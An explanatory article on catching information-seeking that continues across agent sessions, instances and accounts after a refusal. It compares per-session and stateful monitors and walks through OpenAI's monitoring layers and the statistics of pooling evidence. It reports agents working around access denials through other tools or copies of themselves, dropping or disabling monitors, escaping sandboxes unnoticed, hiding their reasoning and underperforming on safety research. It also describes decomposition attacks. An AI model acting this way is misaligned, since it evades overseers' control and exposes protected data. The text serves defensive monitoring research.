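# Correlating information-seeking across sessions, agent instances and accounts after a refusal

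## How a refused request can succeed in another session

Correlating information-seeking across sessions is a way of monitoring AI systems. After a model, a person or an access system refuses to give a requester information, the monitor checks whether the same information later appears in another conversation, with another running copy of the same agent, or under another account. (An agent here is a language model that acts through tools such as databases and browsers.) Most safeguards do not make this check. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, calls them memoryless because they judge each message in isolation and retain nothing between sessions.

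A company's finance employee might use an agent to draft a budget. The agent queries the personnel database for the payroll table, which lists every employee's salary. The database returns an access error because the agent's role doesn't have permission to read that table. The agent notes in its draft that salary data are missing, and the session ends. Forty minutes after the first request, the same employee starts a second copy of the agent on the same budget. This copy has no memory of the first session, and it asks the company's reporting tool for staff costs, with one line per employee. The tool runs under its own, broader permissions, so it returns the salaries that the first copy was denied.

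The ten o'clock log shows a request, a refusal and a stop, so a reviewer would conclude that the control worked. The later log shows an ordinary query to an approved tool and its answer, with no refusal. A reviewer would have to compare the two logs to see that figures the database withheld reached the same task forty minutes later. Even together, the logs don't show whether the access was authorized, because they would look exactly the same if the finance director had approved it by email at twenty past ten.

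The reporting tool acted as what computer security has long called a "confused deputy". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, describes a two-agent version in which an agent that lacks a permission asks one that holds it, and the second accepts the request as legitimate. In a variant, the agent without permission launches a new agent to act for it. The payroll case could have happened without anyone intending it.

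### Terms

A *refusal* is a decision by a model, person or access system not to give a requester certain information. A *session*, also called an episode, trajectory or transcript in papers, is one run or conversation with its own context (the text the model works from). An *instance* is one running copy of a model or agent, and many can run at once without shared memory. An *account* is the identity under which a service records requests, and one person may hold several. The payroll case has two sessions, two instances and probably one account.

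The *seeker* is whoever ends up with the answers, whether that is one agent, a group of agents or a person with many accounts. In the payroll case it is the employee with the finished budget. The term is needed because a seeker does not always correspond to a single account. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish the requests that a service can link from the party that can collect all the answers in one store. They point out that one party may use several accounts, and one account may serve several unconnected people. *Linkage* is evidence that two sessions or accounts belong to the same seeker.

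A *per-session monitor* scores one session using only what that session contains. A *stateful monitor* keeps evidence from earlier sessions and uses it to judge new ones. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. Its per-session monitor is a language model that judges the current context, and its stateful monitor also looks up related contexts from other users' accounts.

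A *campaign* is a set of sessions that serve one hidden objective. *Recall* is the share of campaigns that a monitor catches, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless sessions that it flags or blocks. Brown and colleagues treat a campaign as caught once the monitor denies any one harmful request in it. A campaign of fifty sessions therefore counts as one catch, even if the first denial comes in the last session. Because detection can come this late, they also measure how many turns pass before it.

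### Repeating, splitting and passing on

The payroll case is an example of repetition, meaning a second request for the same information somewhere else. How readily agents keep looking after a refusal depends a good deal on the form the refusal takes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests that each begin just after an agent has met a barrier. In one, a second model had explicitly denied an action and told the agent not to attempt anything substantively similar. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, tried to get round the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In the other, the barrier came from the environment, such as an "AccessDenied" error, and Sol looked for another route in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the tests without its production safeguards. thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2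 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's later finding that the GPT-6.2 models perform similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations.

The error from the payroll database resembles the barrier in the second test, where agents persisted far more often. But in both tests, the agent had just seen the barrier. The second payroll instance never saw one, so even a model that respects every refusal it meets could have sent the 10:40 query.

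A seeker can also split a refused request into parts, none of which asks for the protected information itself. Suppose the reporting tool gives out only team totals. A team of five costs 24,000 a month in March; one member leaves, and the remaining four cost 19,500 in April. If nobody else's pay changed, the difference of 4,500 is the leaver's monthly salary, though managers look at both totals routinely. Azarafrooz's examples include hundreds of harmless questions that together reconstruct an organisation chart or a database schema. Researchers have built test sets of such cases to measure monitors. The one in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) divides each of 253 harmful tasks into three to nine parts, six on average, and uses separate guard models to check that the parts look harmless alone. The parts can be sent in different conversations and even through different tools. *Towards a Unified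 Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that a seeker can spread them over time and over several agents, so that no single party sees the context.

An instance that was refused can also get the information from another instance without asking again. The second payroll instance might save the salary lines in a shared budget folder, where the first finds them the next day. The first instance's log would show that it read a permitted file. Azarafrooz describes how the origin of a sensitive value can be lost, for instance when one session summarises the value in neutral prose and a later session treats the summary as ordinary text.

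A refused request can succeed through another agent even if the two agents never agreed to cooperate. OpenAI reports that in one test by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. Agents can also communicate directly. OpenAI noticed in internal testing that its agents communicate with other agents of the same user, and according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models communicated through unauthorised channels during the July 2026 incident. An agent that holds the information can also disclose it carelessly. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent gave its owner's unredacted bank details to someone else who had asked indirectly.

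### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of all the others. All $n$ tries then fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each try has a 5% chance of success, at least one of twenty tries will succeed about 64% of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a 1% chance per try rises to roughly 60% over ninety tries. A monitor that reviews one session at a time would accurately report that the system refuses correctly 99% of the time, but that figure alone doesn't show the overall chance of success for someone who uses ninety sessions.

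Nguyen and colleagues also ran the experiment, putting 50 harmful requests in their original wording to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023. With one response per request, their stricter automated judge found no harmful answers. With 100 responses per request, it found at least one for 25 of the 50. That count may be too high, because the judge had 100 chances per request to make a mistake and some of the outputs were incoherent. One refusal is a single draw from a distribution of possible responses, so the reason for measuring this way also applies to current models, although the figure itself does not. OpenAI now reports cumulative figures for some risks. It estimates that malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads have an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts against GPT-6 Astra, and a 27.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol.

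Real tries are not independent, though, and the errors run in opposite directions.

Requests differ in difficulty. Imagine that one request in ten has a 50% chance per try and the other nine have none at all. The average is still 5%. But twenty tries at a randomly chosen request now succeed only about 10% of the time, because nine times in ten the seeker is repeating something that will never work. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats this in general. If every try uses a freshly drawn request, the simple formula holds with the average probability. If all $N$ tries go to one request, and success chances vary between requests according to a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$), the chance of success for large $N$ is approximately

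$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. The remaining chance of failure shrinks as a power of $N$, much more slowly than $(1-p)^N$, and slowest when $\alpha$ is small, that is, when many requests almost never succeed.

Learning, by contrast, raises the chance of success, because a seeker who sees which requests pass can choose the next one better. Sun and colleagues show that this feedback alone defeats defences that withstand a single fixed attempt. *Causality Laundering* (2026) makes the related point that the agent also observes denials, which can shape its next step. So 64% is only a reference point, and the actual chance can be higher or lower. In the payroll case, an average success rate would be wrong for both routes. Twenty identical queries to the database are no more likely to succeed than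 one, since the same rule refuses them all, while the first query to the reporting tool is almost certain to work.

Without retries, the same formula favours the defender when a request is split, because the seeker needs every part. If a monitor has an independent 5% chance of blocking each of six necessary parts, it stops the seeker from getting all six about 26% of the time. If the seeker can retry each blocked part once, and the retries are also independent, that falls to about 1.5%.

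### When a second request is legitimate

Asking again after a refusal is often the right thing to do. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, treats denials as part of normal operation. Frequently the user has not granted the permission yet, and the agent can ask for it and retry. *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation of the reviewing model in its coding agent Codex, describes a narrow form of this, in which a person can pick a denied action from a list and approve one retry. The approval covers only that exact action in that context, and the retry still goes through review.

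Whether such a permission covers a later session depends on its scope and when it was given. According to OpenAI, Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. *APPA* (2026), a design for controlling where an agent's data may flow, has a stricter rule for copies, under which a ruling applies only to one trajectory and one call and does not carry over to a forked copy of the agent. Under a rule like that, the director's approval for the ten o'clock instance would not cover the 10:40 instance, and an approval that arrived at eleven would cover neither. *The Agent Knew* (2026), a study of unauthorised actions by agents, counts it as misrepresentation when an agent presents permission granted after the act as prior authorisation.

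Sometimes the second requester has authority that the first lacked, such as a payroll officer who is allowed to read the table. When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-6 Astra, it planned to open advanced cybersecurity work first to a group of testers and then through an access programme called Daybreak Blue, so the same question can properly be refused on one account and answered on another.

Refusals can also be wrong. Models turn down harmless requests often enough that OpenAI tests for it. Access errors, too, may reflect only the limits of a tool. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a sandbox blocked one agent's two attempts to look up the winner of the 2026 football World Cup, and the agent concluded that it had no web access. Another agent in the same role used a different tool and found the answer. The benchmark scored the first agent 0 and the second 1. As in the payroll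 case, a blocked lookup was followed by success through another tool, but here nobody had decided to keep the result secret.

A monitor therefore needs to know why a request was refused as well as that it was. A *refusal record* is a stored note of what was refused, who or what refused it, to whom, why and for how long. The monitor should question the 10:40 query if the database's record reads "role may not see individual salaries", but not if it reads "table locked for maintenance until 10:30". Treating every follow-up as evasion would also penalize behavior that designers want. After a denial, Auto-review instructs the agent to find a materially safer path or to stop and ask, and OpenAI says that Codex often finds such a path.

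### An operator's own agents and a company's customers

How much of this a monitor can establish depends on whose agents it watches. An operator that runs its own agents assigns their tasks, issues their credentials and owns the tools and shared folders, so it can usually look up who started both payroll sessions and whether the director approved anything. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents covers full trajectories, including the models' written reasoning. Even so, the account in the log may not be the seeker's, because OpenAI's audits have found models using other people's credentials.

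A company that serves outside customers sees much less. Brown and colleagues assume a service with tens of thousands of users, where an attacker can open new accounts at will. The company can't see what happens to its answers after it sends them. Part of a campaign may also happen outside its systems, since OpenAI found in its misuse investigations that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in their work. The company can still combine the evidence it has. OpenAI's "safety context" safeguard brings together safety signals across conversations, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes investigations into coordinated attempts to extract its models' capabilities. But the company has to infer links that an operator could often look up, and a wrong inference affects a customer who had nothing to do with the first refusal.

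## The case for judging each session on its own

A service that judges each session only by what it contains can stop whatever looks harmful there without drawing on anyone else's conversations, and it can't wrongly link two customers. Most monitoring of AI agents works roughly this way, because agents produce transcripts and developers built monitors to read them. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) compares what the three companies have disclosed about monitoring the agents they use internally. All three describe layered systems that depend on reading the models' reasoning, which they consider fragile evidence. Developers seldom defend judging sessions separately as a principle, but there are good arguments for it.

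A single session often contains the best available evidence of intent, because reasoning models write out their working (their "chain of thought") before they act. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models commonly stated their plans to subvert a task there, sometimes as plainly as "Let's hack", and that a second language model could read the reasoning and flag it. Suppose the first payroll agent had written that the database refused the salary table and that the reporting tool might not check. A reviewer could learn from that one transcript what the agent was trying to get, that it had registered the refusal, and what it tried next, whereas access logs from two sessions would show only that someone had asked twice.

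The order of the tool calls is evidence too. A safeguard that approves or denies one action at a time can approve every step of a run that leads to an outcome it should have prevented. In 2026 OpenAI took an internal model offline after problems of this sort, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* describes the "trajectory-level" monitoring that OpenAI then developed, which examines the overall sequence of actions. This is still per-session monitoring, but it assesses each session as a whole.

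A verdict on one session is also easier to explain and contest. The Indian business outlet NDTV Profit reports that when OpenAI's monitoring of outside customers flags an agent, it can pause the conversation and give the user information to review. The user can contest the flag because the evidence comes from their own conversation. If the flag were based on a stranger's refused request from two days earlier, OpenAI would have to disclose the stranger's conversation or ask the user to accept the flag without seeing the evidence.

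A per-session monitor also doesn't have to keep anything after the session ends. OpenAI has promised some customers that it will retain none of their data, and its monitoring complies with that promise, although Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) notes that this can limit the context available. A monitor can't compare those customers' sessions from different weeks, but one that reads only the current session loses much less.

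### Enforcement at the resource

If the system that holds the information enforces the access rule, a refusal holds across sessions without a monitor to track it. For example, a payroll database that checks the role behind each query refuses the hundredth agent instance without the required role just as it refused the first. Nobody has to work out who is seeking what or whether two sessions are related.

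OpenAI applies the same idea to whole groups of agents during training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes that restrict a model's privileges, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Every agent in the cluster meets the same barrier, whatever earlier agents have tried. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually test whether they can reach the internet or communicate with agents they should be isolated from. Isolation between agents matters here because an instance with no channel to the others can't give them an answer they were refused.

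A resource can trigger an alert as well as deny access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once ran a cybersecurity evaluation that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure. This triggered a security alert, and no information leaked. The alert depended on what reached the infrastructure, not on anyone reading the model's transcript.

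The weakness is that a rule protects only the route it covers. The company in the payroll case could close the route through the reporting tool by making the tool query the database with the permissions of whoever is asking. That fix works only if the database can identify who is asking. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety, found a potential way for OpenAI's Codex agents to act with their users' full permissions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A database can't restrict an agent more tightly than its user if the agent acts with all the user's permissions. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed the vulnerabilities in its production safeguards, but they did not verify this.

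Split requests are harder to fix. Managers are allowed to see both the March and April team totals, which together reveal one leaver's salary, so no sensible rule about a single query would forbid either. The database could refuse April's total to anyone who already has March's. But it would then have to be a stateful monitor that remembers who received March's total, and it would also have to link requests from different people, because a colleague could ask for April's instead.

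### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents in March 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the company or the user intended. The remainder came mainly from custom or local set-ups. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most capable models at the time. It received everything the agent had seen and done, including tool calls and the chain of thought. More severe cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

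OpenAI found agents calling other versions of themselves to get round restrictions. One transcript can be enough to reveal this, because the calling agent's transcript should contain the restriction, the call to the other copy and the reply. It would not necessarily show what the second copy did to obtain the answer. If a person had started the second copy, as the employee did in the payroll case, the first agent's transcript would not show the second copy at all.

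OpenAI's explanation for most of what it found also supports per-session review. It said the agents were too eager to work around restrictions in pursuit of their user's goal, and that it had seen no evidence of motives beyond the task. A reviewer can see that kind of motive in a single session, because the user's request is at the top of the transcript. OpenAI had also detected no sabotage or scheming, but this is weaker evidence. Although the monitor flagged everything that employees had reported on their own, both could have missed the same behaviour, and OpenAI has since acknowledged that its monitors may miss misbehaviour.

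The coverage figure also needs correcting. METR and Redwood Research tested the monitoring for three weeks from 21 July, as it had worked up to that date. Diario TI reports that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The evaluators also found that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from the monitor. These were engineering faults, which OpenAI says it has mostly fixed, and they aren't evidence against per-session review itself. A monitor that compared sessions would have had the same gaps, and they would probably have affected it more, because it needs to see both sessions to compare them.

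### The four layers of October 2026

By the end of October, OpenAI had a much larger system. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes layers numbered 0 to 3, followed by human response. The early layers use little computing power on a lot of traffic, and the later ones use more on the few cases that remain.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which are small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the numbers a model computes as it processes text (its activations). *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals, reports a clear internal signal when a model exploits a flaw in its task to earn a high score, and probes that detect it in real time. OpenAI sets its probes to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms that result. It is still evaluating whether they detect unfamiliar kinds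 of misalignment, so it also sends the next layer a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag. Frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to that layer.

The random sample is a sound way to estimate what the probes miss within sessions, but it is close to useless for pairs of related sessions. If the probes flag neither session in a pair and OpenAI draws its sample session by session, the sample will include both about once in 400 times. Anthropic reviews some of its internal traffic only by sampling, at a rate of 0.2% according to Diario TI, which would include both once in 250,000 times. Even then, someone would have to notice that the two sessions are related.

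At layer 1, a language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. For frontier training runs and Codex, the review runs at the end of each turn. It also runs whenever the agent fills its context window and has to summarise its earlier work. Diario TI reports that the reviewer has the same context that the agent had when it acted. If another instance received the refusal, neither the agent nor the reviewer has a record of it.

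If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent takes over at layer 2. It can read the transcripts from all of the agent's context windows, check what an evaluation was for, and run code in an isolated environment to test the evidence. OpenAI runs a security investigator for cases that may need intervention and an alignment investigator for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate risk. This layer could recover a refusal that the agent received hours earlier and left out when it summarised its context. But the transcripts still cover only one agent, so the second payroll instance would still look innocent.

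Layer 3 is the first layer to use evidence from outside the session. For sensitive work, which includes internal Codex use, evaluations and training runs, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and information from earlier incidents. Alignment reviewers also compare reports from different cases to find recurring patterns. An investigator with this kind of evidence could, in principle, discover that the figures in the 10:40 budget were the ones the database had withheld at 10:00.

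A case normally reaches layer 3 because something within one session seemed suspicious at both layer 1 and layer 2. OpenAI therefore uses evidence from outside the session mainly to decide whether a suspicion is justified, and much less to find sessions that don't look suspicious on their own. An ordinary query to an approved tool would probably go no further than the first review.

The most urgent alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts pause the work automatically. Because of false alarms, only alerts from frontier training can page someone at night. Other traffic can trigger pages only during working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex traffic. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

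The best evidence for the system is a live case from September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI paused its frontier reinforcement learning. The monitors also raised an early alert when OpenAI replayed the July incident through them. In both cases agents did something plainly forbidden inside a session, which is what the system is best at finding. OpenAI has not published detection rates, so it is unclear how often the system succeeds in general.

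### Violations that no single session contains

CSTM-Bench measures what happens when evidence is spread out, using test cases that each span several sessions. Simple arithmetic shows the limit of judging each session on its own. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless sessions, and each part of a split request looks exactly like a harmless session. The monitor then flags each part with probability $f$ too. If those flags are independent, the chance that it flags at least one part of an $n$-part campaign is $1-(1-f)^n$. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and six parts, the monitor catches about 0.6% of campaigns. Using a more capable model doesn't change this. To catch half of the campaigns, the monitor would have to flag about 11% of all harmless sessions.

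In practice, the fragments of a split-up request are seldom perfectly ordinary, and an agent's reasoning may reveal their purpose. Per-session review works best when one agent splits up the request and does everything itself, because that agent has the whole plan in its context and may well write it down. It works worst when a person or another agent hands out the fragments, since an agent that receives only one has no plan to write down, however readable its reasoning is.

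Something similar happened inside OpenAI, apparently unintentionally. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes a GPT-6 Astra agent that was told never to disable the misalignment monitor in the code it was working on. When it handed the job to a subagent, it loosened the requirement, asking for monitoring "as appropriate" to some reference code. Both agents took this as permission to drop the monitor, and the finished code had none. Someone who read only the subagent's instructions would not have found the original prohibition. The first agent's session contained both the prohibition and the looser wording, yet OpenAI's system neither stopped the run nor gave it the highest severity rating.

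OpenAI has also seen several cases of an agent launching a new deployment with monitoring turned off. The agent itself was still monitored, but no monitor read the new deployment's session. OpenAI has since instructed Auto-review, which it requires for all internal Codex use, to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to terminate workloads that can't show adequate monitoring. Both are again rules enforced at the point of action, and they would help any kind of monitor.

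In another case the evidence existed only as a difference between sessions. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist when it worked on safety research. In most of those sessions the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment, according to the OpenAI report that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The researchers then gave the model coding tasks that were matched except for their description. It met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the task was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities work. A single transcript from the first group shows an agent doing poor work, which is common. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the underperformance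 was strategic, but strategic underperformance would have been just as hard to find from one session.

### Less readable reasoning

The argument from intent also depends on models continuing to write down what they are doing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one frontier model reviews another's actions and reasoning. In the underlying research, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties this arrangement relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

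AISI's tests measured how much a model can do without writing anything. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models could solve would take that student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only under explicit instruction and has no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use.

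OpenAI's measurements support the same conclusion. *astra is hard to monitor* quotes system card passages about a test of whether models can control what appears in their reasoning. For chains of thought of around a thousand tokens (word fragments), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. According to a later system card quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra evades reasoning monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

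OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising models for bad thoughts during training did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught them to hide their intent. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI now leaves a training example's reward unchanged when a monitor flags it, so that the model has no incentive to conceal what the monitor reads. This removes one cause of the decline, but OpenAI attributes much of the recent drop to the models' greater ability, which it does not intend to reverse.

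A monitor can still read the actions. OpenAI's production monitors read reasoning and actions together, and one of its researchers says they still work reliably. AISI tested a harder case, in which the monitor read only the actions of models instructed to escape from a simulated sandbox. In the least protected version of the test, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model was tested with its safeguards turned off and refused in 64% of runs, which suggests that roughly one run in six ended in an undetected escape.

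The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. This is reassuring about elaborate break-ins but much less so about agents getting information they were refused, because asking an approved tool for staff cost figures takes one simple action and hardly any reasoning.

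## The case for pooling weak evidence across sessions and accounts

Several sessions together can be good evidence of a campaign even when none of them would justify an alarm alone. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio: the probability of what a session contains if it belongs to a campaign, divided by its probability in ordinary use. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm at a ratio of 100, and each session in a series shows something that is twice as likely in a campaign. A per-session monitor never raises the alarm, because it never sees a ratio above 2. A stateful monitor can multiply the ratios, provided the sessions are independent. Six sessions give 64, and the seventh brings the total to

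$$2^7=128$$

which is over the threshold.

Campaigns are rare to begin with, so a ratio of 128 doesn't make one 99% likely. If one group of sessions in 10,000 is a campaign, that ratio improves the odds to about 1 to 78. Seven more sessions of the same kind would raise the ratio to 16,384 and make a campaign more likely than not. A ratio of 100 may therefore be enough to justify a closer look, but it is much too low to justify closing someone's account.

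Multiplying ratios also doesn't help if the fragments carry no signal. A fragment that looks exactly like a harmless session has a ratio of 1, and multiplying any number of these still gives 1. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much signal there is in fragments of questions that leading models refuse, mixed with fragments of similar questions that the models answer. They gave Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier, one fragment at a time. It rated a random harmful fragment as more suspicious than a random harmless one 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training it on examples of the same kind raised this to 76%. A classifier that weak is a poor basis for blocking anyone, but the signal it provides can accumulate over many fragments.

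Sessions can also be informative because of how they fit together. For two sessions $A$ and $B$, the combined ratio is

$$\frac{P(A,B\mid\text{campaign})}{P(A,B\mid\text{ordinary})}=\frac{P(A\mid\text{campaign})}{P(A\mid\text{ordinary})}\times\frac{P(B\mid A,\text{campaign})}{P(B\mid A,\text{ordinary})}$$

The last factor can be large even if $B$ looks ordinary on its own. A request for a team's total pay in April is slightly more suspicious if the same person has just asked for March's total and exactly one employee left the team in between. A monitor that adds up separate suspicion scores can't detect this connection, but a language model that reads both sessions might.

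### When pooling is valid

The calculation depends on two conditions. The sessions must belong together, and the monitor must not have picked them because they looked suspicious.

Seven mildly odd sessions from seven unrelated people are seven ratios of 2 about seven different people, and nobody has earned the 128. A monitor that is unsure about the link can allow for this. If each session has a probability $q$ of belonging to the suspected campaign and is otherwise ordinary, a session with a ratio of 2 contributes only

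$$2q+(1-q)=1+q$$

With $q=0.5$, seven sessions give a ratio of about 17 instead of 128, and it takes twelve to pass 100. Pooling is therefore slower when the link is uncertain, but still useful.

Selection does more damage. Suppose the suspicious feature appears in 20% of campaign sessions and 10% of ordinary ones. A session that has it gives a ratio of 2, and a session without it gives 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, which is mild evidence of innocence. Now take a user with 70 sessions, seven of which show the feature. A monitor that collects the seven and ignores the rest will calculate 128. If it counts all 70, the ratio is

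$$2^7\times\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^{63}\approx 0.08$$

or about 13 to 1 against a campaign. Seven in 70 is exactly the rate expected of an ordinary user.

Courts have made this mistake with human suspects. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (Gill, Fenton and colleagues, 2021) discusses Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse who was arrested in 2001, sentenced to life for murdering patients and declared innocent in 2010. Investigators classed incidents as suspicious because de Berk was present, then treated her presence at suspicious incidents as evidence. The case against her also relied on multiplying three p-values (a p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme by chance). Unlike likelihood ratios, p-values can't be multiplied to combine evidence, because their product shrinks even when only chance is at work. For example, three unremarkable p-values of 0.5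 multiply to 0.125.

Even without those errors, the original calculation assumed that nurses are interchangeable. Some nurses experience more incidents for innocent reasons, such as which shifts they work. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010) allowed for this variation in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, using the same data as the court's expert. They found a probability of about one in 49 that a nurse would experience as many incidents as de Berk's 14. The users of an AI service differ at least as much. A professional security tester will set off a cybersecurity monitor week after week, and each new flag adds little information beyond what the first one gave about the person's job.

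The number of people being watched also matters. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for a section of the Royal Statistical Society, compares an unlikely run of deaths to a lottery win, which is improbable for any given person but unsurprising somewhere among millions. If a monitor calculates the likelihood ratio correctly and updates it indefinitely, a harmless group of sessions has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching a ratio of 100. A service that follows 100,000 harmless groups could still expect up to 1,000 of them to reach it.

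### How a stateful monitor works

Companies already pool evidence after an attack. In their 2026 paper on stateful monitoring, Brown and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against thirty targets and split the operation into tasks that looked like routine security work. Anthropic identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Brown and colleagues aim to do this while the attack is still under way.

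The group's simpler 2025 design assumed that the service could trace every request to one user. From as many as 400 requests per user, it kept the 30 with the highest suspicion scores, and a language model read them together to judge the user. Compared with judging requests one at a time, this raised the small safety classifier's score on the same ranking measure only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.79. A larger general model, Llama-3-70B, improved from 0.71 to 0.86. General ability seems to help a model judge scattered requests together, which is encouraging because both models are now old. But false alarms still rose considerably when harmful requests made up only a small part of a user's history.

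The 2026 monitor drops the assumption that one seeker uses one account, and groups requests by their content. Each new request goes through these steps:

1. A standard per-session monitor reads the request and its context and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into a list of numbers, $e_t$, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
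3. The monitor compares $e_t$ with the centre $c_j$ of each existing cluster and finds the closest one, $j^{\star}=\arg\max_j\langle e_t,c_j\rangle$. If even that cluster isn't similar enough, the request starts a new one. Otherwise it joins the cluster and moves the centre slightly.
4. The cluster stores the request alongside earlier ones, drops duplicates and ranks the rest by suspicion score.
5. A second language model, the cross-context monitor, steps in only if the request's own score is fairly high or the cluster has accumulated enough suspicion from other sessions. It reads the new request together with the cluster's most suspicious entries, and allows or denies the request.

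A cluster triggers step 5 only if its $k$ highest scores add up to more than a set threshold and $k$ earlier entries each exceed a minimum. Several moderate scores together can therefore bring in the second model when none would alone. The second model's instructions give more weight to a pattern that recurs across sessions than to repetition within one, and describe the suspicion scores as hints rather than proof. Most requests stop at step 4, so there is hardly any delay for about 99% of traffic.

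Because the clusters ignore account names, opening a new account doesn't break the link between requests. But a cluster only groups similar requests, which may come from unconnected people, so the second model has to distinguish a campaign from a popular subject.

The design also comes close to breaking the rule about selection, because it judges a cluster by its most suspicious members. If 1% of harmless requests score above the minimum and $k$ is five, a cluster of 50 harmless requests will very rarely contain five such scores, but a cluster of 1,000 will contain about ten. The sum of the top scores is therefore not a likelihood ratio, and a cluster can pass the threshold simply because it is large. Brown and colleagues chose their thresholds using held-out data, which controls false alarms as long as live traffic resembles those data. The second model can also dismiss a cluster after reading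 its entries, though it sees only the most suspicious ones and not the hundreds of ordinary ones around them.

This monitor would probably miss the payroll case. The two budget requests might well end up in the same cluster, since both concern staff costs. But neither looks suspicious, so both would get low scores and the second model would never read them. The monitor keeps suspicion scores but doesn't record that a database refused someone. An operator could make it take refusals into account, for example by raising the score of any request that closely resembles one recently refused. That would be a small change to step 1, although nobody has tested it on this system.

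### Results in simulated traffic

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues built an attack that spreads cybersecurity tasks across separate sessions and accounts. They hid 50 of these campaigns in harmless traffic from coding agents and web conversations, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every attack conversation. At the higher ratio, one run might contain 272 attack conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. They repeated the test five times with fresh background traffic. The stateful and standard monitors both used GPT-4.1 mini, so the difference between them comes from the memory, not a better model.

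| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
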